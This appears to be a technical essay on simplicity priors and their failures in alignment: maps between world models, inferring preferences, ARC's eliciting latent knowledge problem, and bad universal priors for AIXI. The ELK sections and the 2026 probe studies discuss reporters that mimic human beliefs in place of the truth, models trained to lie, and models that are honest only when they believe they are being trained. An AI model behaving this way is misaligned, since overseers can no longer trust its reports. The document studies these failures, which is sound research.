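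A program for σ∘φ can consist of a program for φ, a program for σ, and a fixed piece of code that joins them. A program for φ can likewise be built from programs for σ∘φ and the inverse of σ. The description lengths of the two maps therefore differ by at most about the length of a program for σ or its inverse, plus a constant. Suppose the old model contains ten sealed boxes that the agent can neither open nor tell apart. Any reordering of the boxes is a symmetry, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 of them. A 22-bit number can specify any one of these, so the resulting maps are all within about 22 bits of each other, apart from the constant. If the agent's goal concerns the contents of one particular box, this small difference determines which box the agent cares about.

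Symmetries are the most general source of prediction-equivalent maps, but not the only one. For example, a model might contain diamonds, which come from mines, and fakes, which come from factories and pass every test the agent can perform. Swapping diamonds and fakes is not a symmetry, because mines would then produce fakes. But if a stone is already on the table, mapping it to a diamond or to a fake gives the same predictions about all later tests. Inferring people's goals from their behavior leads to similar ties, because different pairs of a planner and a reward function can produce the same actions.

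### How many maps can be close to the best?

If many maps are nearly tied, an agent that chooses among them by length is relying on the reference machine for a lot of information. There is a limit to how many there can be, and it follows from Kraft's inequality. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the codeword lengths l₁, l₂, … satisfy

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1.

Bédard proves this by assigning each codeword of length l a segment of length 2^(−l) in the interval from 0 to 1. The segments don't overlap, so their total length is at most 1.

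So at most 2ᵐ maps can have codewords of m bits or fewer. If a code gives all eight rotations the same length, that length is at least 3 bits. On a ring with a million cells, it would be at least 20 bits. Many maps can tie exactly only if they all have fairly long descriptions.

This limit concerns the maps alone. To include the data D, let the two-part length of a map f be K(f) + K(D|f). Here K is prefix complexity, with both world models and the agent's actions given as extra input throughout. Every two-part length is at least K(D), the length of the shortest description of the data, minus a constant. The question is how many maps can have a two-part length of at most K(D) + d.

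Published theorems of this kind count programs or finite sets, but the argument works for maps as well. Define

m(D) = Σ_f 2^(−(K(f) + K(D|f))),

where the sum is over all maps f. Adding this up over all possible records D gives

Σ_D m(D) = Σ_f 2^(−K(f)) Σ_D 2^(−K(D|f)) ≤ Σ_f 2^(−K(f)) ≤ 1,

by applying Kraft's inequality first to the descriptions of the data and then to the descriptions of the maps. A program can also approximate m(D) from below, because a longer search can only find shorter programs, which make the terms larger. A function with these two properties is called a lower semicomputable semimeasure. It resembles a probability distribution, but its values can add up to less than 1, and one can approach them without knowing how close one is.

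The coding theorem, which Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, use in its conditional form, implies that no lower semicomputable semimeasure can exceed 2^(−K(D)) by more than a constant factor. So there is a number C, the same for all D, such that m(D) ≤ C · 2^(−K(D)). If N maps have two-part lengths of at most K(D) + d, each contributes at least 2^(−K(D)−d) to m(D). Therefore N · 2^(−K(D)−d) ≤ C · 2^(−K(D)), and

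N ≤ C · 2ᵈ.

The bound also holds, with a different constant, if the data term is −log₂ p instead of K(D|f), because K(D|f) is at most −log₂ p plus a constant.

Counting programs leads to the same result and shows what C contains. Each map provides its own program for D, made up of a fixed piece of code, the shortest program for the map, and the shortest program for the data given the map. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, builds two-part descriptions with finite sets in this way. According to a lemma in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the number of programs of length at most L that output a string x is at most a constant times 2^(L−K(x)). If the fixed piece of code has 50 bits, it contributes a factor of 2⁵⁰ to C. A bound that large is useless for a ring with eight rotations. It is more informative about growth, because each extra bit of d can at most double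 the bound. When d = 0, the bound is a constant. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a related result for programs: the number of shortest descriptions of any object is at most a universal constant.

The value of d is measured from K(D), not from the length of the best map. If an old model predicts poorly under every map, even the best map may be 1,000 bits above K(D). The limit on the number of maps within 5 bits of the best one is then C · 2¹⁰⁰⁵, which excludes very little.

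A related identity makes the factor 2ᵈ easier to understand. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, use finite sets as models. A set S that contains the data x is a model of x, and its two-part description names S and then gives the position of x in a list of its members. The excess of this description's length over K(x) is, up to a constant,

K(S | x*) + [log₂ |S| − K(x|S)].

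As before, x* is the shortest program for x, and |S| is the number of members of S. The term in brackets, called the randomness deficiency, measures how untypical x is as a member of S. It can't be negative by more than a constant, so if the excess is d bits, someone who has x* needs at most about d more bits to pick out S. With d bits, one can distinguish only about 2ᵈ models.

### Many models imply a cheaper one

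When many models of the same complexity fit the data equally well, there is often a simpler one that fits as well. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved a theorem to this effect, and Vereshchagin and Shen state it in a convenient form. Suppose that a string x of n bits belongs to at least 2ᵏ different sets, each with a complexity of at most i bits and at most 2ʲ members. Then x also belongs to a set with a complexity of at most i − k bits and at most 2ʲ members. Both i − k and j are subject to an error of order log n.

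For example, let x be a million bits long, and suppose it belongs to 2²⁰⁰ different sets, each with a 1,000-bit description and 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ members. Then x also belongs to a set of about the same size with a description of about 800 bits, give or take some multiple of log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits.

The proof is a counting argument. A program can list all the sets with complexity at most i and at most 2ʲ members. There are about 2ⁱ of them, so together they contain at most about 2^(i+j) strings, counting repetitions, and at most 2^(i+j−k) strings appear in 2ᵏ or more sets. Packing these strings into new sets of 2ʲ members each takes about 2^(i−k) sets, so specifying the new set that contains x by its number takes i − k bits.

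There is no way to know when the original list is complete, so the procedure has to pack in batches, and too many batches would leave too many partly filled sets. To avoid this, whenever a string reaches 2ᵏ appearances, the procedure also packs every string that has reached half that many. At least 2ᵏ/2 more sets then have to appear before another batch is necessary.

Vereshchagin and Shen give an example of the waste that the theorem removes. A random n-bit string x belongs to the set of all n-bit strings, which is easy to describe. It also belongs to the set of all n-bit strings except y, where y is another random string. The second set is no better as a model of x, but its description needs about n more bits to specify y. There are almost 2ⁿ sets like this, one for each choice of y, and putting y back gives a shorter description. The map that treats carbon as lead in one distant galaxy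 is a similar case. If the model contains a trillion galaxies, there are about 2⁴⁰ maps with one such exception. Most of them take about 40 more bits to describe than the map with no exception.

The theorem has serious limits for close comparisons between maps, because its logarithmic terms hide any saving of a few bits, and a tie between eight maps corresponds to k = 3. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi warn in *Algorithmic Statistics* that for regular data with short descriptions, such terms can "eliminate all significance". Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe their results as "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and suggest using them as a guide to results about more familiar statistical models.

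The theorem also doesn't exclude ties between a few very different models. For example, a random string of n bits belongs both to the set of all strings with the same first half and to the set of all strings with the same second half. Each set takes about n/2 bits to describe, and picking out the string takes another n/2, so the totals are equal. Yet knowing one set doesn't help to describe the other. Gács and colleagues compare the general problem to deciding which information in a painting is relevant, which might be the image, the brush strokes or something finer, depending on what interests us.

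The theorem's most important limit is that it counts different sets, not different maps. Prediction-equivalent maps give the same probabilities to all observations, so they correspond to a single model of the data. On the ring without a landmark, the eight rotations count as one, so the theorem gives no way to choose among them. The map that spreads every new cell evenly over the old ones has a shorter description in that case, because it predicts the constant readings perfectly and doesn't need the 3 bits that specify a rotation, but it leaves the agent with nothing to pursue.

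In the basic version of the theorem, the set with the shorter description is newly constructed and need not come from any map. Vereshchagin and Shen also report a version for restricted families of sets, such as all the strings that differ from some central string in at most r places. This version requires only that a program can list the family, and its proof finds a shorter description of one of the original sets.

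We can apply this version to maps by converting each map's probabilities into finite sets, which adds another logarithmic error. If 2ᵏ maps of the same description length make different predictions but fit the data equally well, at least one of the corresponding sets has a description about k bits shorter. A program can then search through the maps until it finds one that produces this set, so some map also has a description of about that length. But the search stops at the first map with the right predictions. If the old model has symmetries, several maps produce the same set, and the program may find one that assigns the utility to different states than the agent's designers intended.

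## Simplicity applied to human preferences and to a model's knowledge

Researchers have studied simplicity in two problems that resemble choosing a map: using people's behavior to infer what they want, and using an AI system's internal state to infer what it knows. In both problems, the simplest candidate can be wrong.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who watches a person act and tries to work out the person's goals. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every combination of a state and an action a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. All the person's skills and biases belong to the planner.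 A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π.

The observer is assumed to know π completely, including what the person would do in states that never come up. Watching the person for longer therefore can't help, and all compatible pairs are prediction-equivalent.

Every reward function R is compatible with the policy π, because some planner ignores R and returns π. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from behavior, reports a proof that an inferred reward will transfer to new environments if the observed ones differ enough. This doesn't help if the planner can be anything, because a planner that ignores rewards can fit the behavior in every environment. An observer who acts on the wrong reward function can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that, for any policy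 the observer follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple pairs does not solve this problem, because three absurd pairs are always nearly as simple as the simplest pair.

- (p_π, 0): the indifferent planner p_π returns π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is 0 everywhere. This person wants nothing and acts by rote.
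- (p_g, R_π): the greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to the action that π prescribes and 0 to all others. This person wants to do exactly what they do.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p_g picks the action with the lowest reward. This person hates everything they do and always does the worst thing available.

All three pairs are compatible with π. The indifferent planner returns π by definition, and the greedy planner returns π because R_π is highest for the action π prescribes. In the last pair, the two minus signs cancel, since −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

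### Two propositions about simple pairs

To compare lengths, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations that a sensible programming language should be able to express briefly:

- f₁(p) = (p, 0)
- f₂(R) = (p_g, R)
- f₃(p, R) = p(R)
- f₄(p, R) = (−p, −R)
- f₅(π) = p_π
- f₆(π) = R_π

Combining these functions gives four operations on pairs. F₁ = f₁∘f₅∘f₃ computes the policy and builds the indifferent pair from it. F₂ = f₂∘f₆∘f₃ builds the greedy pair, F₃ = f₄∘F₂ builds the negative of that pair, and F₄ = f₄ reverses the signs of both elements of any pair.

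Let K_L be Kolmogorov complexity on the reference machine L. Armstrong and Mindermann call L c-reasonable if none of the four operations ever adds more than c bits:

K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c for every pair (p, R) and every i.

Two pairs have comparable complexity if their lengths differ by at most c bits. The propositions below keep the paper's numbering.

**Proposition 7.** If L is c-reasonable, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair compatible with π.

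To prove it, let (p, R) be the shortest compatible pair. Since p(R) = π, F₁ turns this pair into (p_π, 0), which is therefore at most c bits longer. The same argument with F₂ and F₃ gives the bound for the other two pairs.

**Proposition 8.** If L is c-reasonable and (p, R) is compatible with π, then (−p, −R) is also compatible with π and has comparable complexity.

F₄ turns (p, R) into (−p, −R), which is also compatible because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The new pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the original. Applying F₄ again restores the original, so the two lengths differ by at most c bits.

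The proofs are this short because the definition of c-reasonable does most of the work. The paper gives no value for c, but we can calculate part of it in Tromp's binary lambda calculus. Let X be the shortest term for a compatible pair, with the pair coded as a function that hands p and R to its argument. If λλ1 stands for the number zero, the indifferent pair is

λ(1 (λ(X (λ1))) (λλλλ1)).

Applying X to the identity function λ1 gives p(R), which is π. The λ in front makes a planner that ignores its input, and λλλλ1 returns zero for every state and action. Everything except X takes 26 bits. In this language, the theory that a person wants nothing is therefore at most 26 bits longer than the best theory of what they want.

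Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their main claim is false in some languages. For example, a language could give the true pair the code "0" and every other pair an extremely long code. That language is still c-reasonable for some c, as every universal language is, because each of the four operations has a program of finite length. But c would have to be enormous, since reversing the signs would turn a one-bit description into a very long one. The propositions are informative only when c is small, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't settle which languages count as reasonable.

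### Is the sensible pair longer?

Proposition 7 doesn't show that the rule picks a degenerate pair, because the true pair could be the shortest, with the degenerate ones up to c bits longer. A difference of 26 bits corresponds to prior odds of about 67 million to one in favor of the shorter pair. Proposition 8 has the same limitation, because the two extra minus signs could make the reversed pair slightly longer than the true one.

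Armstrong and Mindermann must therefore also claim that any pair that matches human judgments about rationality is much longer than the shortest pair. They call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. One is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and people give conflicting answers to a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior without finding one.

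The chain rule for prefix complexity makes the conjecture more precise, although the paper doesn't use it. A short program computes π from any compatible pair, so up to a constant

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs have about K(π) bits. The disadvantage of the sensible pair is therefore K(p, R | π*), the number of bits needed to pick it out for someone who already has the shortest program for the person's behavior.

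This weakens the argument from intricate biases. Biases affect behavior, so every program for π has to reproduce them, and they lengthen all the compatible pairs. The important question is whether the shortest program for π already computes something like a reward and a plan. If it does, a few bits may be enough to point to them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem of inferring rewards, thought a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. If this is true of people, the conjecture could be false.

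Disagreements between people are better evidence that a sensible pair of preferences and mistakes may take more bits to describe than a degenerate pair. If there are a thousand defensible ways to separate what someone wants from the mistakes they make, picking one takes about ten bits. That could be enough to make the sensible pair's description longer, but a different description language could reverse such a small gap.

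The argument has less force in physics, although physicists also explain the history of the universe with a pair, laws and initial conditions. They could use a degenerate pair instead, in which the initial conditions are the entire history and the laws do nothing. Either pair predicts that history. The division matters for what would happen under different initial conditions, which physicists can often test by setting up a similar system differently. No such test can separate planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy π, because π already covers every situation.

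Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs stay near the minimum when the measure also counts running time, provided that the planner has access to the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't exclude them either, because one part of each pair is very simple. Even if both parts had to be about equally complex, one degenerate pair could describe a person in half of the states and another in the rest.

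### How this compares with maps

Reversing the signs of p and R resembles applying a symmetry to a map. Rotating the ring of eight cells changes which cell is valuable but not what the agent expects to observe. Similarly, reversing the signs changes what the person wants but not what they do. In both cases, the description lengths of the two candidates differ by at most about the number of bits needed to describe the operation that turns one into the other.

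An agent looking for a map is in a better position than the observer, though. It already has a utility function and only needs to carry it over, whereas the observer has to find one. The map also has to preserve the dynamics. On the ring, this requirement left eight of more than 16 million functions, while the condition p(R) = π excludes no reward function. The agent also has both of its world models in full. An outside observer may not, because an agent's behavior only partly identifies its world model, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes.

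### Adding normative assumptions

People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They propose building a small set of them into the observer and learning the rest from data.

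An appendix illustrates one candidate with a poker game in which Alice has a full house against Bob. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or perhaps she wants to please Bob by letting him win and concluded from his confidence that he would. Both explanations fit the call, even though their reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation.

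The appendix suggests looking at how Alice reached her decision. If her algorithm estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when her chances are above one half, she wants money. If it estimates her chances from Bob's behavior and calls when they are below one half, she wants Bob to win. This only works if we know which part of Alice's brain represents the cards and which represents Bob. Finding that out is itself a problem of mapping brain states to the terms we use for beliefs.

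*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later essay, accepts that a good account of someone's preferences may not be the simplest way to predict them, because its purpose is to help us satisfy those preferences. More recent methods add assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns to map behavior directly to rewards using tasks with known rewards, so the labels provide information that simplicity can't. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assumes that irrational behavior comes from imperfect memory and infers the details of that memory from what people do. This greatly narrows the choice of planners, but the inferred preferences are only as good as the assumption about memory, and the method also assumes that the person knows how the environment works.

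### The two reporters

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and its reporter could be a direct translator or a human simulator.

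The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. For example, the human might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at every point in space. The translator can then search those points for the diamond and report its region.

The human simulator, which only works out what a person who saw the video would believe, is formally a map as well. The video is part of the predictor's state, so the simulator is a function from the predictor's states to the human's beliefs that depends only on the video. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a search for any mapping between the two models may find the simulator.

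People provide the training answers, and the developers only use cases that people understand well, such as ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. In these cases, what a person would believe is also true, so both reporters fit all the training answers.

If people make mistakes in the training answers, the data favor the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. Suppose that 1 percent of the answers are wrong and that the simulator predicts exactly which ones. A two-part code that uses the translator has to encode the errors as random exceptions, which adds about 0.08 bits per answer. If the translator's description is 10,000 bits shorter than the simulator's, its total code stays shorter up to about 124,000 answers.

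### When the wrong reporter is simpler

A complexity penalty fails when the translator becomes longer than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that counts the people in a room. The translation may be fairly short if the predictor works with rigid bodies, but it gets longer if the predictor works with molecules, then atoms, then fields. The simulator stays the same length, so the penalty eventually selects the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

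The reference machine affects when this happens but can't prevent it. As long as the two lengths differ by less than a few hundred bits, switching between Tromp's two machines could change which is shorter. Once the simulator is shorter by more than 747 bits on one machine, it is also shorter on the other. For a large enough predictor, the simplest reporter is the same in every practical language but is still the wrong one, so a large gap shows only that the choice doesn't depend on the language, not that it is correct.

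The simplest-map rule makes this problem worse because K_U(φ | O₀, O₁) takes both world models as given. The human's model, which was the largest part of the simulator's description, no longer counts toward its length. The simulator only has to add an inference procedure and a way to find the video, while the translator still has to define every human concept in the predictor's terms. Under this measure, the simulator may be shorter even when the predictor is small.

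Christiano and colleagues also examine penalties that don't rely on length alone, such as a penalty on computation time. The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences about what is happening in the vault, while the simulator has to do inference in the human's model from scratch. They consider this penalty more promising, but it fails if inference in the human's model is easy or if the predictor has so many variables that reading them takes longer than that inference.

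Another idea is to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. The translator would produce nonsense with the wrong predictor, whereas the simulator needs only the video. But a simulator could have a description of the right predictor built in and output nonsense when given any other. This adds few bits if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics with simple laws can be even when it has a huge number of variables.

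The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or react to small changes in the predictor's state. A variant of the human simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human would consider possible. If the human simulator is much simpler than the translator, this variant is too.

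Compatible planner-reward pairs agree on everything that could be observed, but the two reporters disagree when a thief has fooled the camera, and someone who opened the vault could see which was right. The developers can't train on such cases because they don't know the right answers, so the available data don't break the tie, though other data could. Two maps between world models can also agree on everything that could be observed, or they can differ only in observable cases that are missing from the available data.

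*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* analyzes how far human feedback, meaning the values people give to what they observe, determines the values of what really happened. The remaining ambiguity depends on the model of human beliefs but not on the person's true values, so in principle one can calculate it before collecting any feedback.

### Work on reporters in 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an evaluation simulator as an agent that gives the answers its evaluator would consider most likely to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, then, under some technical assumptions, every agent that performs optimally however conditions change is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training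 but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that favors no optimal agent over another may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

A simplicity penalty is one way to make a strategy non-indifferent, so the second theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorems assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so the risk of getting a simulator exists even when no translation between world models is needed.

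In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested a similar ambiguity in language models. In a simple game, a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to recover the bit. On trials with an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be measuring either. The training penalized large weights, which is a kind of simplicity preference. Such a penalty can select one probe without determining whether it measures the true bit or the prescribed answer.

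The outcome varied between models. Jayabahu scored the probes on trials with a rival. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random trial with bit 1 above a random trial with bit 0, so 0.5 is chance. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to rivals every time, the average score was 0.006, which means the probes ranked almost every pair backwards. For a Mistral model that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the score was 0.969. In a plainer version of the game, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both perfect on trials with allies, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

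Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the Gemma and Mistral models. These probes had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. Training on both kinds also requires the correct answers for trials in which the model lies, and developers don't have those answers when they can't check the vault.

Probes trained on easy cases don't reliably work on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes generally fail on new tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), however, reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies.

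*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. In deployment, developers would ask it for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. But the model would never have seen an ideal evaluator, so it would have to extrapolate, and it could arrive at the beliefs of a very careful human instead of the truth.

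The Alignment Research Center now hopes to distinguish good behavior from bad by its causes. *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's 2026 account of its plans, describes a search for mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do in training. Researchers would use these explanations to predict how a network will behave in new situations, and then to define a better training objective. An explanation could reveal, for example, that a model "only tells the truth when it believes it is being trained". Christiano gives the center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

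## Universal priors that make an agent misbehave

If an agent chooses a map by description length and then acts on it, a badly chosen reference machine can lead to bad actions as well as bad translations. No published work appears to examine this for maps. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines it for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers all computable environments at once, giving more weight to those with shorter programs, and doesn't translate between world models. For almost any behavior someone chooses, there is a universal machine on which AIXI will stick to that behavior, however much it observes.

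### How AIXI uses a universal prior

At each time step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. A universal prior assigns a positive weight w_ν to every computable environment ν, and the weights add up to at most 1. (The exact class is slightly larger, since it includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.) A common choice is w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), so that each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. The weighted sum of all the environments is the universal mixture,

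ξ = Σ_ν w_ν ν.

AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected total reward under ξ, counting later rewards less than earlier ones. No program can compute its choices exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by AIXI's own prior, though other agents may get more reward in a particular environment.

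Changing the reference machine changes K(ν) and therefore the weights. Leike and Hutter use a short lemma to change the weights directly. Let ρ be any environment in the class, and let q and q′ be rational numbers with q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1. Then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture. The proof is that every environment ν now has weight q·w_ν, which is still positive, and ρ has an extra q′. A prior can therefore put 99.9 percent of its weight on a single arbitrary environment and still be universal. The machine that outputs a favorite map after reading a single bit works in a similar way.

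### The indifference prior

The first bad prior is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose that it has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define a machine U′ on which every program starts with m extra bits, s. U′ runs the rest of the program, p, on the ordinary machine U, but wherever s contains a 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one:

U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s).

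Suppose that in environment p, pressing a button earns a reward of 1 and leaving it alone earns 0. If m = 1, U′ has two versions of this environment, 0p and 1p, and in 1p the agent earns the reward by leaving the button alone. The two programs have the same length, so they have the same weight, and both actions have the same expected reward. If m = 100, each step has its own bit. Even after 99 rewarded presses, the agent expects the same reward at step 100 whether or not it presses the button.

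Every policy is optimal under this prior, so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the machine can rotate them instead of swapping them.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. It also has to be designed for a particular m, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

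### The dogmatic prior

The second bad prior doesn't need a finite lifetime. Choose any computable policy π, where a policy is now a rule that gives an action for every possible history. It can be a very bad policy, such as always doing nothing. Let ν be an environment that produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the agent's first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter combine the two as

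ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. By the lemma, ξ′ is a universal mixture. They call the corresponding prior dogmatic, because fear of endless zero reward keeps the agent loyal to π.

Their theorem concerns an agent that has followed π so far. If continuing with π has an expected value above ε under ξ, then π's next action is the only optimal one under ξ′. Values are discounted averages of future rewards, so they lie between 0 and 1.

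The proof has two steps. The first is to calculate how much the agent believes in ν after a history h. The weights of ν and ξ start in the ratio 1 to ε, so ν's share of the total is 1/(1 + ε). Bayesian updating multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the observations. As long as the agent follows π, the two probabilities are equal, so ν's share stays at 1/(1 + ε). If ε = 0.01, ν's share is about 99 percent both at the start and after a million steps.

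The second step compares the values of the available actions. Following π has the same value under ν and ξ, and by assumption this is more than ε. Leaving π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most

[1/(1 + ε)] · 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] · 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

For example, if ε = 0.01 and the agent expects an average reward of only 0.02 from π, it will keep following π. Deviating would be worth at most 0.0099, even if ξ predicted maximum reward forever afterward.

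A single action that departs from π could refute ν, because ν predicts with certainty that the reward will be 0 after any such action. But the agent has no reason to try one until it expects almost no reward from following π.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it guesses correctly, and the policy π guesses every third bit correctly and the rest wrong. An agent that is dogmatic about π scores 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2. In another example, a game with several slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any machine with a nonzero expected reward.

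AIXI does succeed at guessing bits if it maximizes only the next reward. It learns which of π's guesses will be wrong, and for those bits it expects almost no reward from following π, so it has little to lose by guessing differently. The first reward for such a guess refutes ν.

### Interpreter costs of the bad machines

Requiring short interpreters might exclude these machines. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of the interpreters between each bad machine and the ordinary one. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a third machine.

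| Prior | Cost of running the bad machine's programs on the ordinary machine | Cost of running the ordinary machine's programs on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) + O(1) | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for the ordinary machine on itself, and O(1) stands for a constant.

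The thesis defines the dogmatic prior as ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ, where ξ is the ordinary mixture and ρ is a mixture of environments that penalize any departure from π. For ε = 0.01, −log₂ ε is about 6.6, so the ordinary machine's programs need only 7 extra bits on the dogmatic machine. (The weight of ε/2 in the formula above would add 8 bits.) A machine can therefore be harmful even if its interpreter for the ordinary machine's programs is short. A smaller ε strengthens the dogma, and each extra bit of interpreter length halves the expected reward π needs for the agent to keep following it.

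The other direction provides some protection because the bound includes the length of a program for π. A complicated policy could take thousands of bits, but "always take action 0" takes very few, and K(U) can be around 200 bits, judging by Tromp's self-interpreters. Limiting the length in both directions could therefore rule out elaborate dogmas but still allow a dogma of doing nothing.

The Gödel prior is a problem for AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl considers only policies that it can prove don't overestimate their own reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. The proofs use a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The prior's reference machine runs a search for a contradiction in PA alongside every program, and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the search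 never succeeds, so the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any policy. Two machines can therefore give every string the same description length and still lead to different behavior if the agent has to prove things about its machine.

### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is its expected value averaged over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same prior as the agent. Leike and Hutter show that it can score very badly when the two priors differ. On a fixed test, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any AIXI, there is a test on which it scores at most ε while some other policy scores at least 1 − ε. This test gives weight 1 − ε to an environment in which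 AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action to a reward of 1 forever. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some test.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This property doesn't depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it. If two policies act differently after some history, there is a computable environment that produces this history and then rewards only the first policy's choice.

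### Why prediction is safer than action

The same priors do little damage to a system that only predicts. Solomonoff induction uses a universal prior to predict the next symbol of a sequence. If a program generates the sequence x, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of K(x), so changing the reference machine changes this bound by only a constant. The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 would add at most 7 bits to K(x).

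A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so each mistake lowers the weight of the hypotheses that predicted wrongly. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. Its beliefs about the value of its own policy converge to the truth, so a dogmatic agent can end up with false beliefs only about actions it never tries. Leike's thesis concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

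*Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in algorithmic information theory usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for all machines, because the universal priors of two machines stay within constant factors of each other. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that these theorems are consistent with arbitrarily poor decisions, because the error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large for a particular sequence.

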